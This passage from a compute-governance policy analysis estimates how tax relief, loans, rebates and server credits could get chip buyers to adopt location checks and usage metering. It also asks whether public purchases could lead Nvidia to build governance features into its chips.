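The table shows what each lever could offer the main groups of buyers. The dollar figures are only rough because they come from the earlier worked examples.

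| Buyer | Levers that reach it | What it would buy anyway | What it loses by refusing | Stopping diversion | Overseeing AI developers | Verifying an international agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US hyperscalers | Federal deduction, state sales-tax relief, a possible server credit | Millions of chips at sites it can account for, without usage metering | About $1,950 per chip from the deduction and $4,700 from Texas's exemption | Minor | Essential | Essential |
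| US AI developers that rent | The same tax relief, through their cloud companies | Whatever chips the cloud company offers | Perhaps a higher rent | Minor | Essential | Essential |
| Non-US neoclouds | Export loans, partnership money | Nvidia chips with the location software that Nvidia now requires | About $850 to $7,600 per chip from a cheap loan | Essential | Minor, unless American developers rent from them | Important |
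| Partner governments | Loans, guarantees, joint investment | Chips under the terms of an export licence | The same loan savings, or the whole project if nobody else will lend | Important, as hosts and inspectors | Minor | Important |
| Universities | Time on research computers | A small number of chips or rented hours | $60,000 of computing in the earlier example of an award | Minor | Minor | Minor, except for trials |

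The large American companies already do most of what a government would want them to do to prevent chip diversion. They keep their chips in known data centres and can account for them. Epoch AI assumes, rather than shows, that nobody diverted chips sold to hyperscalers, CoreWeave or xAI, but the known smuggling cases mostly involve other companies.

Paying Microsoft to switch on location checks for its chips in Virginia could add a million governed chips to a programme's total without preventing any smuggling. An anti-diversion programme should therefore measure its success among the smaller companies in the last row of the ownership table.

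Neoclouds may depend more on Nvidia than on any government lender. Nvidia has disclosed $32 billion of commitments to neoclouds and $118 billion of guarantees in total, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Signals AI Financing Flywheel Will Continue, But ‘Disciplined’*. The guarantees are more than three times EXIM's total commitments in its 2025 financial year. Nvidia could make location reports a condition of this support as well as of its sales. Public loans would then matter mainly for neoclouds that Nvidia doesn't support, and for chips from other designers.

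When the goal is to oversee AI developers, the same hyperscalers become the most important buyers. Cloud companies record customers' use to bill them, but none is known to let a regulator read signed usage records from its chips. On-chip metering is still at the design stage, so almost any chip that began to report its use would be a gain over current practice.

At $1,000 per governed chip, if hyperscalers would have run location checks on 95% of the chips anyway, each additional chip with location checks costs $20,000. If they would have metered none, each additional metered chip costs $1,000.

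However, hyperscalers might refuse metering. The earlier example of a loan to a partner government assumed a shortfall of $3,000 per chip for usage metering and inspections. If a hyperscaler's shortfall were the same, losing the $1,950 deduction would not persuade it to accept metering, but losing the Texas exemption would, unless it could build in another state.

A single refusal would also leave a large gap. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing, and if it stayed out, regulators would learn nothing from the programme about the models Google trains on its own chips, even if every other hyperscaler joined. But officials would have to negotiate with only about seven owners to cover most of the computing that the leading developers use.

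An international agreement would need both groups, as well as China. American tax relief and loans could in principle influence the owners of more than three-quarters of AI computing, but not Chinese companies, which own just over 5%, or about 1 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI, a developer with that much computing could run dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and newer models take more computing, but a party to an agreement would be unlikely to ignore that capacity.

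### What an additional metered chip would cost

These levers would add few location checks on American hyperscalers' chips, so the cost estimates below are for usage metering. They compare a public research computer, a tax credit for servers and a rebate to a chip designer. None of the prices is a market price.

In the low case, designers adapt the performance counters already in chips, and no operator would have metered its chips without the programme. In the high case, metering requires the $740 tamper-resistant module from the earlier example, and 90% of the chips would have reported their use anyway, perhaps because customers had started asking for such reports.

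The other assumptions depend on the lever:

- The research computer has 10,000 chips. Setting up the reports and running them for five years costs $1 million in the low case and $5 million in the high case, when the government also pays for the modules. It would have bought the computer anyway, so the purchase price doesn't count.
- The server credit is worth 35% of the price, or $26,250 per chip, and companies claim it for 1 million chips. They pay for the meters themselves.
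- The rebate covers 5 million chips. The government pays the designer $50 per chip for firmware in the low case and $740 for the module in the high case. Operators then switch on metering in half of the chips that would otherwise have gone unmetered.

| Lever and case | Public cost | Chips paid for | Additional metered chips | Cost of each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research computer, low | $1 million | 10,000 | 10,000 | $100 |
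| Research computer, high | $12.4 million | 10,000 | 1,000 | $12,400 |
| Server credit, low | $26.25 billion | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | $26,250 |
| Server credit, high | $26.25 billion | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | $262,500 |
| Rebate to designer, low | $250 million | 5,000,000 | 2,500,000 | $100 |
| Rebate to designer, high | $3.7 billion | 5,000,000 | 250,000 | $14,800 |

The research computer is cheap under the low cost estimate, but it provides almost no oversight of the leading AI developers because they don't use such machines. The money makes more sense as funding for a trial.

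Whether the rebate is the best value depends on how many operators turn the meter on. It reaches millions of chips, but the designer receives the money even if no one uses the meter. If operators switched it on in only 1% of the chips in the low case, each metered chip would cost $5,000 instead of $100. A $50 payment to Nvidia gives a hyperscaler that dislikes metering no reason to turn it on. The rebate would therefore probably need to be paired with a legal requirement or a payment to operators. The money would be wasted if, without the rebate, the designer would still have built the meter and the same operators would still have switched it on.

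The server credit costs far more per chip, but it pays the company that controls whether the meter is on. A bonus of one percentage point, worth $750 per chip, would cut the cost per additional chip to $750 in the low case and $7,500 in the high case. That assumes companies would accept metering for that amount, which seems doubtful for hyperscalers.

The low case is closer to today's market. But by the time chips with secure meters go on sale, operators may want them for their own reasons, as some evidently wanted Nvidia's location software. A programme designed now should therefore check what buyers are doing when it opens rather than rely on estimates made years earlier.

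### Could public buyers change every Nvidia chip?

In the earlier example, a designer selling a million chips a year would put a feature in every chip only if the buyers who insisted on it made up at least 3.2% of sales. Nvidia is much larger than that designer.

Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, a rate of about $430 billion a year. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) gives the split by customer:

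| Customer type | Quarterly revenue | Share of data-centre revenue | Growth in a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hyperscalers | $60.1 billion | 56% | 71% |
| AI clouds, industrial companies and other enterprises | $47.5 billion | 44% | 195% |

The figures have no separate category for governments or universities, but they let us rework the example at roughly Nvidia's size. Suppose the company sells 10 million chips a year at $40,000 each and makes $30,000 on each one, in line with its gross margin of about 75%. As before, the feature costs $100 million to develop and $20 per chip to add, and buyers of 2% of the chips would leave because of it.

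Development and unit costs come to $300 million a year, or 0.1% of Nvidia's $300 billion profit. Losing sales to buyers who object to the feature costs another $6 billion. Nvidia would break even if 2.1% of its sales came from buyers who would go elsewhere without the feature. If nobody objected, 0.1% would be enough.

At this scale, the cost of the feature hardly matters. Nvidia has to weigh the buyers it would lose without the feature against those it would lose because of it. A small public share could therefore be enough for a feature that nobody minds, such as a better device key, but would not be enough for one that even a few per cent of customers strongly dislike. Usage metering may be such a feature, and operating licences very likely are.

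In this example, 0.1% of sales is 10,000 chips a year and 2.1% is 210,000. An order the size of Isambard-AI's would fall short of both figures. Solstice's 100,000 chips are ten times the lower figure but less than half the higher one. Each order counts toward only one year's sales, so Nvidia would need to expect similar purchases every year it kept the feature.

Purchases that governments support but don't make themselves are far larger. Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for projects that build a foreign country's own AI capacity. According to Epoch AI, these projects brought in 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025. PYMNTS's *Nvidia Signals Business as Usual Under Interim CEO* reports that revenue from them has since more than tripled. If the governments behind these projects jointly required a feature, their combined share would be several times the 2.1% threshold.

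But corporations own most of these projects, and governments support them partly to depend less on the United States. Some would probably stop buying from Nvidia if it added a feature that an American agency could read. If sovereign projects made up 15% of Nvidia's sales and the buyers of a third of those chips left, their departure alone would cut sales by 5%. Buyers of at least that many chips would have to insist on the feature to offset the loss.

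A single hyperscaler could have more influence. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft accounted for about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, Meta for about 13%, and Amazon and Google for about 9% each. If a tax condition led one of these companies to insist on a feature, that company's orders would far exceed the threshold. Google and Amazon could also make a more credible threat to leave Nvidia than a university could, because they already have their own chips.

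The shortage weakens every such threat, and PYMNTS reports that Nvidia expects strong demand to continue through 2028. Public buyers may have more influence if they agree on a specification now but set the deadline for a time when the shortage is likely to have eased.

Even a governance feature in every Nvidia chip would leave much of the market ungoverned. Google's own chips accounted for almost 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about a fifth of the world total. At that time, Anthropic was using about 500,000 H100-equivalents of Amazon's Trainium chips at one campus in Indiana, roughly two-fifths of its estimated computing. It also rented Google-designed chips. A regulator that relied on Nvidia's meters would have missed all the work done on the Amazon and Google chips.
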